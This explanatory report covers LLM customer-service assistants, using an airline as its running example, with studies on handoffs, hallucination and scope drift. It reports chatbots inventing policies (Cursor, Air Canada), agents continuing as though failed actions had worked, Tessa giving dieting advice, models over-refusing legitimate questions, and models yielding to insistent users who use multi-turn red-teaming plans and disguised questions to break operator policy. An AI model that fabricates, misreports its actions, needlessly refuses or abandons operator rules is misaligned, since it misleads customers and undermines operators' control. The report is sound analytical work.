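When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points in repeat contacts in the suitable chats, which makes the daily result less reassuring. Only 17% of chats received a rating, though the share was similar in both groups.

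Customers who never dealt with the model got slightly better service. Workers with the model's help switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else. This small improvement applied to 94% of chats, so it cancelled out the large drop in the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would fall below its level without the model once the model handled more than about 18% of chats. At that point, the 0.09 gain on 82% of chats would roughly equal the 0.41 drop on the other 18%.

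### When a person takes over

Human workers could take over a chat from the model in three ways at Taobao. In a technical escalation, a monitoring program detected that the customer wanted something the model couldn't handle, such as a refund for a cancelled flight during a chat about baggage. In an emotional escalation, the program detected frustration or distrust in messages such as "are you even a real person?" Workers could also step in on their own judgment before the program raised an alarm.

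Wang and colleagues matched each of the model's chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They matched on the customer's history, the subject, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the first message.

| What happened | Share of the model's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.86 lower |
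| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The percentage changes in chat length given here differ from the paper's because the paper reports differences in log length directly as percentages. The two are close for small changes, but the paper's "64.6 percent" drop for chats the model finished alone is really about 48%.

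Customers whose chats were escalated for technical reasons waited longer, but ended up as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. Wang and colleagues think the alarm came too late, since these handoffs tended to happen near the end of a chat, after the customer's mood had soured. They also found that workers made less effort after emotional alarms, sending 8.9 messages on average, against 10.0 after technical ones. A language model that graded the chats rated 44% of them as proactive after emotional alarms, against 58% after technical ones. The workers' empathy scores were about the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues compare the reduced effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

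That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The differences in effort are modest, and a worker who joins near the end may have less left to say. The matching also makes emotional escalations look worse than they were. It used what was known at the start of a chat, but a chat counted as an emotional escalation only if the customer later became upset. Some customers would also have become upset while chatting with a person, and the comparison group mixes them with all the customers who stayed calm.

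The same flaw favours the model in the chats it finished alone, because the difficult ones had already left that group. Yet customers rated these chats, all of which a containment rate would count as successes, 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person. These chats account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Repeat contacts did not rise in these chats, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the model's style of communication.

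Better timing would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, though it does seem to help. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier, and their customers came back no more often than the comparison group's, and perhaps less often. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a bonus for quality on the chats they handled themselves, while for the model's chats Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume. This difference can't explain why technical handoffs went so much better than emotional ones, but it gave workers little reason to step in when one of the model's chats was going wrong.

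Human workers can also take over from a chatbot too quickly. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer-service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. The model suggested replies to the workers rather than writing to customers itself. With its suggestions, workers answered 22% faster and sent more messages, and their replies improved most in empathy. But when a customer had just come from a chatbot that failed, a very fast reply made them suspect that they were still talking to a machine, while a slower one improved their mood. The suggestions also did little for customers with repeat complaints, such as deliveries that kept going wrong, because better wording didn't fix the deliveries.

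Alibaba also tried having the model suggest replies to its workers, a few months before it let the model talk to customers directly. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the trial covered 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience and about 2.56 million chats. The Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service* reports that chats became shorter and ratings rose, although the best workers did slightly worse, probably because they relied on suggestions that were worse than their own replies. So ratings at Alibaba rose when a person checked the model's replies before sending them and fell when the model wrote to customers directly. The two trials involved different workers and chats, so the contrast is only suggestive.

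An airline that lets the model talk to customers needs a sign of trouble that appears before they get angry. Mood is a poor signal, partly because it shows late and programs judge it badly. At NatWest, automatic and human graders agreed on 79 to 92% of yes-or-no judgments about matters such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration. Counting failed attempts would be easier. A customer who has to rephrase "stick me on the Friday one" a second time has plainly not been understood, and is probably not yet furious. The airline could offer a person at that point and pass on the whole conversation so that the customer doesn't have to explain again, though this would lower the containment rate.

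## Why does the assistant invent answers, and how often?

Customers who believe a false answer don't rephrase their request or lose their temper, so they don't alert the airline to the problem. Suppose the airline lets a language model reply when no intent matches, and message C ("will my insulin survive the cold in the hold?") gets this answer: "Yes, our holds stay above 5°C. You can also check one medical bag of up to 5 kg free of charge." The airline has unheated holds on some of its planes and no free allowance for medical bags. Both statements are hallucinations, the usual term for fluent statements that are false or have no support in the model's sources. Hallucinations start with the way a model learns to write.

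### Likely text can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how real texts continue. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

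Each of those answers looks like a birthday because pretraining teaches a model what birthdays look like. The model can learn spelling from almost any text because the same words recur, but it can't work out one person's birthday from text about other people. The paper gives a rule of thumb for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training texts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule comes from an old statistical method that uses the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

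The general proof compares writing with judging. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a test that mixes the two half and half and asks which are true. A language model can take this test if an engineer counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

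err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

If a model classifies a false statement as true, it must give that statement a fair amount of probability, so it will sometimes write it. If the model classifies a true statement as false, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the remaining probability has to go to false statements because there are far more of them.

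The example of guessing one person's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_test is 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

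The result holds even if the training texts contain no errors, so cleaning them would not be enough to prevent invention. Invention is not inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but such a model has failed to learn the language. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training texts must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. The airline's old assistant avoids invention in the second way, by having a very narrow range of answers.

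### Why the model rarely answers "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train the model further, often partly to stop it inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers because of the tests developers try to do well in. Most of the leading tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than the one that answers "I don't know", and developers who choose the higher scorer will choose the model that guesses.

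A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero only when:

p > k / (k + 1)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. An airline that wants answers only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right would need a nine-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would help much while the well-known rankings still reward guessing.

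Some rankings now give a little weight to avoiding hallucination. In the October 2026 version of its general index of model ability, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to not hallucinating on it. The firm also runs a test of legal work in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

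### How often do current models guess?

The factual test is called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. It measures what a model can recall. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page on the revised version, the firm defines the hallucination rate as:

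wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a fully correct one, so it leaves out the questions the model gets right.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both ran at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

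A model that knows more is not necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. This means it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it fails to answer correctly (12 of every 21). For LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, that rate is only 8%.

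These differences fit the argument about incentives. If guessing came only from gaps in a model's knowledge, the most knowledgeable models should not be among the heaviest guessers. The rate can also fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. (The firm changed the questions in October, so the 51% and the later 59% are not comparable.)

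For the airline, the important number is how many customers get a false answer, which depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly in the first place:

| Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers at a 59% rate | Wrong answers at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| 70 | 18 | 1 |
| 10 | 53 | 4 |

The bottom row is worrying. A model may be able to answer most general questions about flying with insulin, but it has probably seen few of this airline's own rules. It might get one in ten questions about those rules right from memory, and a model that guesses freely would then misinform more than half the customers. The table assumes that the rate stays the same when the questions get harder, which is not a safe assumption. It also applies a rate from expert questions to customers' questions, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

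### How message C gets a false rule

Many airlines let passengers bring medical supplies on top of their normal allowance, and the training texts presumably include plenty of their web pages. An airline is therefore likely to write a sentence that begins "You can also check one medical bag of up to", and the next word has to be a weight. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.40, "10" 0.35 and "7" 0.10. All three are wrong because the assistant's airline has no such allowance, but the model will still pick one and continue the sentence.

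Lowering the temperature doesn't help. Near zero the model would choose "5" almost every time, so an engineer who repeated the question would keep getting the same rule and might well take it for a real one.

Documents supply the missing rules, but only if the search finds the right ones:

| What the search returns for message C | What the customer may read |
|---|---|
| Nothing about medicines | A rule typical of other airlines |
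| A page on refrigerated cargo for drug companies | "The hold is refrigerated" |
| Last year's baggage rules | A fee or limit that no longer applies |
| The current paragraph on medicines | The right rule, perhaps with an invented detail added |

The search can fail because customers and documents use different words. A passenger may write "pens" where the baggage rules use "injectable medication". In many systems the language model writes the search terms, so the search also depends on what the model already knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" rather than "Model Context Protocol" will search for the wrong thing.

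An outdated page is harder to catch than a missing one because the reply matches its source word for word, even though the fee it gives the customer is wrong.

Even with the right page in its prompt, a model can get the contents wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. Researchers call this an intrinsic error because it contradicts the prompt. An extrinsic error contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the wrong birthdays did. An assistant that works from documents can make both kinds of error.

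Reviewers found errors in 9 to 12% of conversations with T-Tech's referral assistant, which worked from documents. These errors include mistakes other than invented answers, so the figure is an upper limit on how often the assistant made things up.

### Inventing results as well as facts

An agent that can use tools can be wrong about more things. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected situations where agents had gone wrong in earlier tests, froze each one just before the critical decision, and had a model choose the next step. A second language model then judged whether that step was faithful to the instructions, what had already happened, and what the agent could observe.

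In one group of situations, someone asks the agent a question that makes sense in the conversation but falls outside its task. In one example, the agent had to ask a colleague, Sarah, for permission to delete some code repositories. Sarah asked a question that its instructions didn't cover, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks" with no basis for that estimate. The airline's assistant is in the same position with the insulin question. A real customer asks it in the right place, but nobody prepared the assistant for the subject.

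In another example, an agent was telling employees about problems with their passwords. After finishing with Mike, it tried to open a conversation with Mark, but the click failed. The agent carried on as though the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. An airline's agent could make the same mistake if the reservations system timed out. It would write "Done, you're on the Friday flight" because it had requested the change, even though the change never went through.

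Zhang, Sun and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary wrong actions. An agent hallucinates if it offers a seat on a 13:00 flight that isn't in the search results, whereas booking the 9:40 flight because it misjudged what the customer wanted is an ordinary mistake. They found that the strongest models of the time still hallucinated, and that open models were closer to commercial ones than people had expected. Because they chose situations that were likely to make agents fail, their results can't be used to estimate how often an airline's own agent would fail on an ordinary day.

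### The login policy that never existed

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out. Some wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam", which told them that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*, Fortune). eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

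There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was looking into a bug that logged people out.

The invented policy is the kind of text a language model is likely to produce, because software companies do limit the number of devices on a subscription and do give security as the reason. It also explained what the customers had noticed, so they had good reason to believe it. The true answer was that nobody in support knew yet. A prepared apology would have annoyed these customers, but it would not have given them a false reason to leave. Goldman's article also mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

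### What wrong advice does to trust

Customers tend to think less of an assistant after discovering that it misled them. An August 2026 study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest examined how this happens (summarised in Nordqvist, 2026, *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*). The team first interviewed 25 people who had come across wrong AI answers while shopping online. Then 590 people from 15 European countries each read a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information.

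Readers of the false recommendation scored the assistant 4.48 on average for how badly it had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 among readers of the accurate one. People who gave higher scores were more sceptical and wanted to check more. They also rated the assistant as less competent and adjusted their trust in it more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less inclined to use the assistant again or buy the product. Once the analysis included the change in trust, the false recommendation had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

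The first of these links is solid, because the team decided at random who read which scenario. The later links are weaker, because they connect answers that the same people gave in the same survey, so the order of causes is partly an assumption. The participants volunteered online and reported what they would do, which often differs from what people do.

Some participants also saw a notice about how the system worked, but it did not significantly change how the false advice affected their expectations. Interviewees generally cared less about apologies and explanations than about changes that would prevent the next error, which suggests that Truell's apology mattered less than fixing the bot.

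The scenarios can measure disappointment only in people who realise that the advice is wrong. A passenger wrongly advised to pack insulin in a suitcase doesn't find out until the insulin is ruined.

### Giving the model the rules

Retrieval grounding is the obvious remedy for missing rules. The airline could train its rules into the model instead, but whenever a fee changed it would have to retrain the model, which is harder than replacing a document. Kalai and colleagues also cite a finding that training a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first and then raise it.

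Grounding does not make the model's tendency to guess irrelevant. Suppose customers ask 100 questions about the airline's rules, and the search finds the right passage for 85 of them. The model misreports the passage in two of those cases. For the other 15 it has nothing useful to go on:

- A model that guesses 59% of the time gives about 9 more wrong answers, for a total of 11.
- A model that guesses 4% of the time gives about 1 more, for a total of 3.

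Most of the errors made by the model that guesses freely therefore come from the small share of questions where the search failed. The airline can reduce these errors by improving the documents or, perhaps more quickly, by choosing a model that guesses less.

T-Tech's grounded model made far fewer errors than the intent-based assistant it replaced, but the company had first filled many of the gaps in its written rules. An airline that connects a model to an untidy folder of old PDFs is unlikely to get the same result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also warn that outside knowledge often fails to keep agents faithful to the information in front of them, and can even make them less faithful.

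Most of the ongoing work is keeping the documents current. Each one needs an owner who will remove outdated content, such as last year's baggage rules, on the day the new rules take effect. Every search also adds a little delay, and the assistant has to turn away questions that the documents don't cover.

### Checking the reply before sending it

A second program can catch some of the statements the model invents. It splits the reply into separate statements and compares each one with the passages that the search returned. In the insulin reply, "our holds stay above 5°C" and "one medical bag of up to 5 kg free of charge" would be separate statements, and the passages would support neither. The program can then delete them, have the model generate another reply, or transfer the conversation to a person.

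Another approach needs no documents. It asks the model the same question several times, or in several forms, and compares the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite work that uses inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations, and their own birthday question shows why this can work, since three different dates can't all be right. The method fails when the model repeats one wrong answer, as it might with the 5 kg limit, and it multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

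Checking also blocks good replies. Suppose 50 of the airline's 1,000 replies contain an unsupported statement, and the checker catches 40 of them but wrongly objects to 5% of the other 950. It then blocks about 48 good replies along with the 40 bad ones, and 10 bad ones still reach customers. Whether the checker is worth using depends on what happens to a blocked reply. If a person picks it up within a minute, the customer loses little. If the assistant sends the fallback "Sorry, I didn't understand" instead, the customer gets no answer and the airline has paid for a reply it didn't use.

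Checking replies also makes customers wait longer. Chat assistants usually display a reply word by word as the model writes it, which hides much of the delay, but a checker that needs the whole reply prevents this. On the telephone, the customer hears silence during the wait. Comparing replies with the documents also won't catch a reply that accurately repeats an outdated document.

### Getting the model to hold back

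The easiest step is to add an instruction such as "if the passages don't contain the answer, tell the customer that you don't know". This is worth doing but weak on its own. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays even though the question told it to answer only if it knew. Training works better when developers reward the model for holding back if it doesn't know, which is probably one reason for the gap between 59% and 4%. Most airlines can't train a leading model themselves, but they can check how often it invents answers before they buy it.

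Holding back has a price, because some guesses are right. Suppose that a model is 95% likely to be right about 60 of 100 questions, 60% likely for another 25, and 20% likely for the last 15:

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Best choice when a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | Nothing |
| Only if more than 50% likely to be right | 72 | 13 | 15 | 1 point |
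| Only if more than 90% likely to be right | 57 | 3 | 40 | 9 points |

Moving from the first row to the second removes 12 wrong answers and loses only 3 right ones. Moving to the third removes 10 more wrong answers but loses 15 right ones and leaves 40 customers without a reply. An assistant that recommends films should probably stop at the second row, while one that answers questions about medicines should go to the third.

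This only works if the model's confidence helps predict whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal signals and its answers to questions about its own certainty help predict this, but a company would have to test that on its own customers' questions.

Users also quickly lose patience with an assistant that only refuses. One Cursor customer told Fortune that support had sent her the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI, without solving her problem, and that she had stopped using the product. An assistant that cannot answer a question should therefore refer the user to further help, such as a member of staff or a telephone line that somebody answers.

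### Fixed text for prices, refunds and safety

For a few subjects, the airline can send prepared text instead of text written by the model. When the model classifies a message as being about medicines, the program sends a paragraph approved by someone with medical training. For prices, the program inserts the fee from the database into a prepared sentence. For bookings, the program writes "Done. You now leave on Friday" only after the reservations system has confirmed the change, so a timeout can't produce a false confirmation.

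The model can still choose the wrong paragraph, and a paragraph can go out of date, but every rule a user receives will be one that an employee wrote. The program has to send the paragraph directly, because a model that retypes it may change the meaning.

Fixed text is less varied and fits each question less well. A parent who asks about a child's insulin pump gets the same paragraph as a man with a spare pen, and has to find the relevant line in it. Staff also have to write and review each paragraph, the same work that made the list of intents so expensive. The airline can keep that work small by reserving fixed text for subjects such as insulin, refunds and dangerous goods, where one wrong sentence could harm someone's health or lose them a lot of money. The model can answer questions about a cello or a wedding cake if it is given the baggage rules.

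## Why does the assistant leave its assigned role?

Scope drift occurs when an assistant answers questions or takes on roles its operator did not intend. An airline's assistant can do this even when its replies are true. Scope drift happens in three ways.

The assistant may answer questions that have nothing to do with the service. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for help ordering a pizza while discussing a refund. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) mentions a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. The company pays for the computing and has to explain any embarrassing answers.

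The assistant may also go from giving information to giving advice it was not designed to give. A passenger who learns that insulin belongs in the cabin bag might then ask how to adjust the dose across six time zones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical research software, where users may ask about treatment when the tool is meant for questions about settings. An answer could breach regulations or professional norms even if it is medically correct.

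Finally, the assistant may give in to a customer and contradict company policy. For example, a passenger with a non-refundable ticket keeps arguing for a refund, and after the fifth message the model writes that the airline will make an exception. The topic is within the assistant's role, but the answer is wrong. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research in which models under sustained pressure often adopted the user's view.

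### Limits made of words

The airline's old assistant can't discuss pizza because nobody wrote a reply about pizza. A language model can discuss almost anything, so the airline restricts it with a system prompt, a text at the start of the model's input that customers don't see. It might read "You are the airline's assistant. Discuss only flights, bags and check-in, and follow the fare rules." The input also contains everything the customer has written and the model's own earlier replies. Developers train models to put the system prompt above the user's wishes, which makes them strongly inclined to follow it, but they can still do otherwise. Developers also train models to be helpful, which works against this when a customer wants something the airline has ruled out.

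In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They used a language model to write 300 policies for companies in 30 industries, including one that bars a school's assistant from editing students' essays. Ordinary models readily edit essays, and a standard filter for harmful content would not flag the edits, so only the policy forbids them.

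Six models clearly broke the policy's rules in 10 to 19% of their replies to forbidden requests when the policy was not in the system prompt. With the policy there, the share was between 0.2% and 3.9%. For five of the six, it stayed about as low when the forbidden request followed a few permitted ones. A second language model then played an insistent user who worked towards the forbidden request over as many as seven turns, trying up to five plans for each rule. At least one plan succeeded for 25% of the rules with OpenAI's GPT-4o and for 84% with the small Qwen3-8B.

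An airline's customers will rarely try five plans, so the higher figures apply to a determined user. They are also rough, because a language model judged the violations and agreed only moderately with human judges. Varshney and colleagues attribute the violations to training that rewards helpfulness and consists mostly of single questions. This is plausible, since OpenAI's two models, which the company had trained to put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted the insistent user best. But the researchers ran no controlled test of the cause.

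Newer models are better at following a simple order of authority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) cites a score above 99% for GPT-5.4 on conventional tests in which a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's. On a test with up to twelve levels of authority, the same model scored 39.5%, and the best of ten leading models scored 42.7%.

Pandey tested agents that received both a company's written procedure and a stored record of the user's preferences. When the two conflicted, the agents did not consistently follow either one, and the order of the two in the input affected the result. Even with a rule that the procedure takes absolute precedence, the two stronger of the three open models failed to comply 3 to 10% of the time. In 89% of all runs the agent did not mention the conflict, so neither the customer nor the company would have noticed it.

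### Do the limits weaken as a conversation gets longer?

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises several studies in which models moved away from their instructions as a conversation went on, in one case within eight rounds. The usual explanation is that as more text follows the opening instructions, they receive a smaller share of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input. *DIAL* (2026) reports that an instruction given only in the first message had almost no effect by the tenth turn. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy on standing instructions fell by 27% on average between the first and last turns when testers added or replaced instructions during the conversation.

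Other results don't fit the explanation that models forget their instructions as a conversation gets longer. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 turns. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models broke their instructions within six turns, when the conversation filled at most 6.3% of their context window. Forgetting can't explain that, and part of the cause may be that models adapt to the user's latest message. The content of a conversation therefore probably matters more than its length, at least in short chats like most of an airline's.

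Repeating the instructions helps in either case. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model went over its word limit as conflicting requests accumulated, then kept to it again after the testers restated the limit. The airline's program could add a short reminder to every customer message at almost no cost.

### Tessa

The case closest to this subject is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered on its website. University researchers designed it to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which led users through eight prepared conversations on subjects such as exercise, the media and healthy eating.

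The team read 52,129 messages from 2,409 users and found common faults of prepared text. When a user asked how to do what Tessa had just suggested, it replied that it didn't know yet. When another user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" But the researchers could find such replies and rewrite them. By March 2020 they had made many changes. They reviewed 26,305 of these messages from then on and found only a few minor errors.

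Tessa did well in a clinical trial, and NEDA put it on its website in February 2022. In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and make more use of Tessa, though it later described these as separate decisions. News of the closure led Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, to try the chatbot in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon told her how to lose weight. According to the Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), it recommended that she count calories and weigh herself every day. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

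NEDA first blamed outsiders. It told Cheddar that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that somebody had hacked its chatbot, Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, wrote to VentureBeat about "bad actors trying to trick Tessa".

Cass's statements contradict the claim that Tessa had no generative part. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said in the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the company had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he described the change as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies.

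So Cass, not the researchers, made the change, by its own account. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design, said her team had written every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users, and she was no longer involved in Tessa's development. She told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023) that she didn't know how the dieting advice had got in.

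NEDA and Cass still disagree about whether NEDA consented to the change, and their public statements don't settle the question. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

NEDA had some warning. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws says this message was prepared text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a reply from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson says she doesn't know which reply he means.

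Cass counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 that Tessa exchanged over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%. This understates how common the fault was for the people at risk, because most of the messages were presumably not about losing weight. The share of weight questions that got dieting advice would be a better measure, but nobody has published it.

The usual safeguards would probably not have prevented the advice. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and that its replies carried disclaimers. But authoritative sources recommend losing weight slowly by eating less. Doctors consider this generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but it is dangerous for somebody with anorexia. A hallucination check flags unsupported statements, and sources supported this advice. A filter for off-topic questions would probably not have stopped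 it either, because healthy eating was one of Tessa's eight subjects.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that trial results for one version of a chatbot don't carry over to an upgraded one. NEDA had evidence that Tessa's prepared text helped users, but no such evidence for the version of the chatbot on its website in May 2023. Sharp and colleagues also doubt that Tessa was ever fully rule-based, because it included an algorithm that judged whether a user's message was positive or negative. But that algorithm only helped choose among replies people had written, so it could not have produced a diet plan.

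The parcel company DPD had a less serious failure in January 2024. A customer provoked its support chatbot into swearing and criticising the company, and one post about it got 800,000 views in a day, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD switched off the AI part of the chat. It said that it had used AI there successfully for years and that the error followed a system update the day before. At both DPD and NEDA, the trouble followed a change to software that had seemed safe, so a company needs to repeat its tests after every update, including those made by a supplier.

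### How well do models keep to a narrow role?

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured scope drift directly. It turned each model into 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and an HR helper. Each assistant's system prompt set out its role, what it should and must not do, a fallback reply for other questions, and examples of good answers and refusals. These prompts were more careful than many real ones.

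The tests used three sets of questions:

- **In-domain questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each one belonged to the role.
- **Direct off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as chemistry, law and world religions.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** Another language model rewrote each exam question to look like a request the assistant should serve, while keeping what it asked. A bank's assistant might get a chemistry question dressed up as part of a question about an account.

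A good assistant accepts the in-domain questions and refuses the rest. The table gives the results in English for some of the models.

| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
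| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best commercial models of 2025 did well on all three sets, and the cheap ones failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly every exam question, while GPT-4o mini turned away a third of the customers it should have served. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. It raised refusals of direct questions from 82% to nearly 100% in one version of Qwen-3 and cut them from 97% to 38% in another of almost the same size. There seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models, so an airline would itself have to test whichever model it plans to buy.

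The paper's abstract gives the failure rate of three large open models on disguised questions as 70.72%, but that figure is the increase over their failure rate on direct questions. The failure rate in the detailed results is about 83%.

Few passengers will disguise a chemistry question, so refusals of direct questions are a better guide to ordinary use. Even the direct questions are easier to refuse than many real ones, because exam questions are far from any assistant's subject.

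The models also became more likely to answer off-topic questions after they had answered one. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that the personnel assistant had answered and followed each with another off-topic question. Llama 3.3's refusal rate for direct questions in that role fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral and Google's Gemma 3 still refused nearly all the direct questions, but far fewer of the disguised ones. This fits how models generate text, since an off-topic answer already in the conversation makes another one a likely continuation.

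A reminder in the prompt helped a great deal. After each user message, Lei and colleagues added an instruction to disregard the text above and return to the system prompt before answering.

| Model | Disguised questions refused, before → after | In-domain questions accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 4% → 85% | 100% → 98% |
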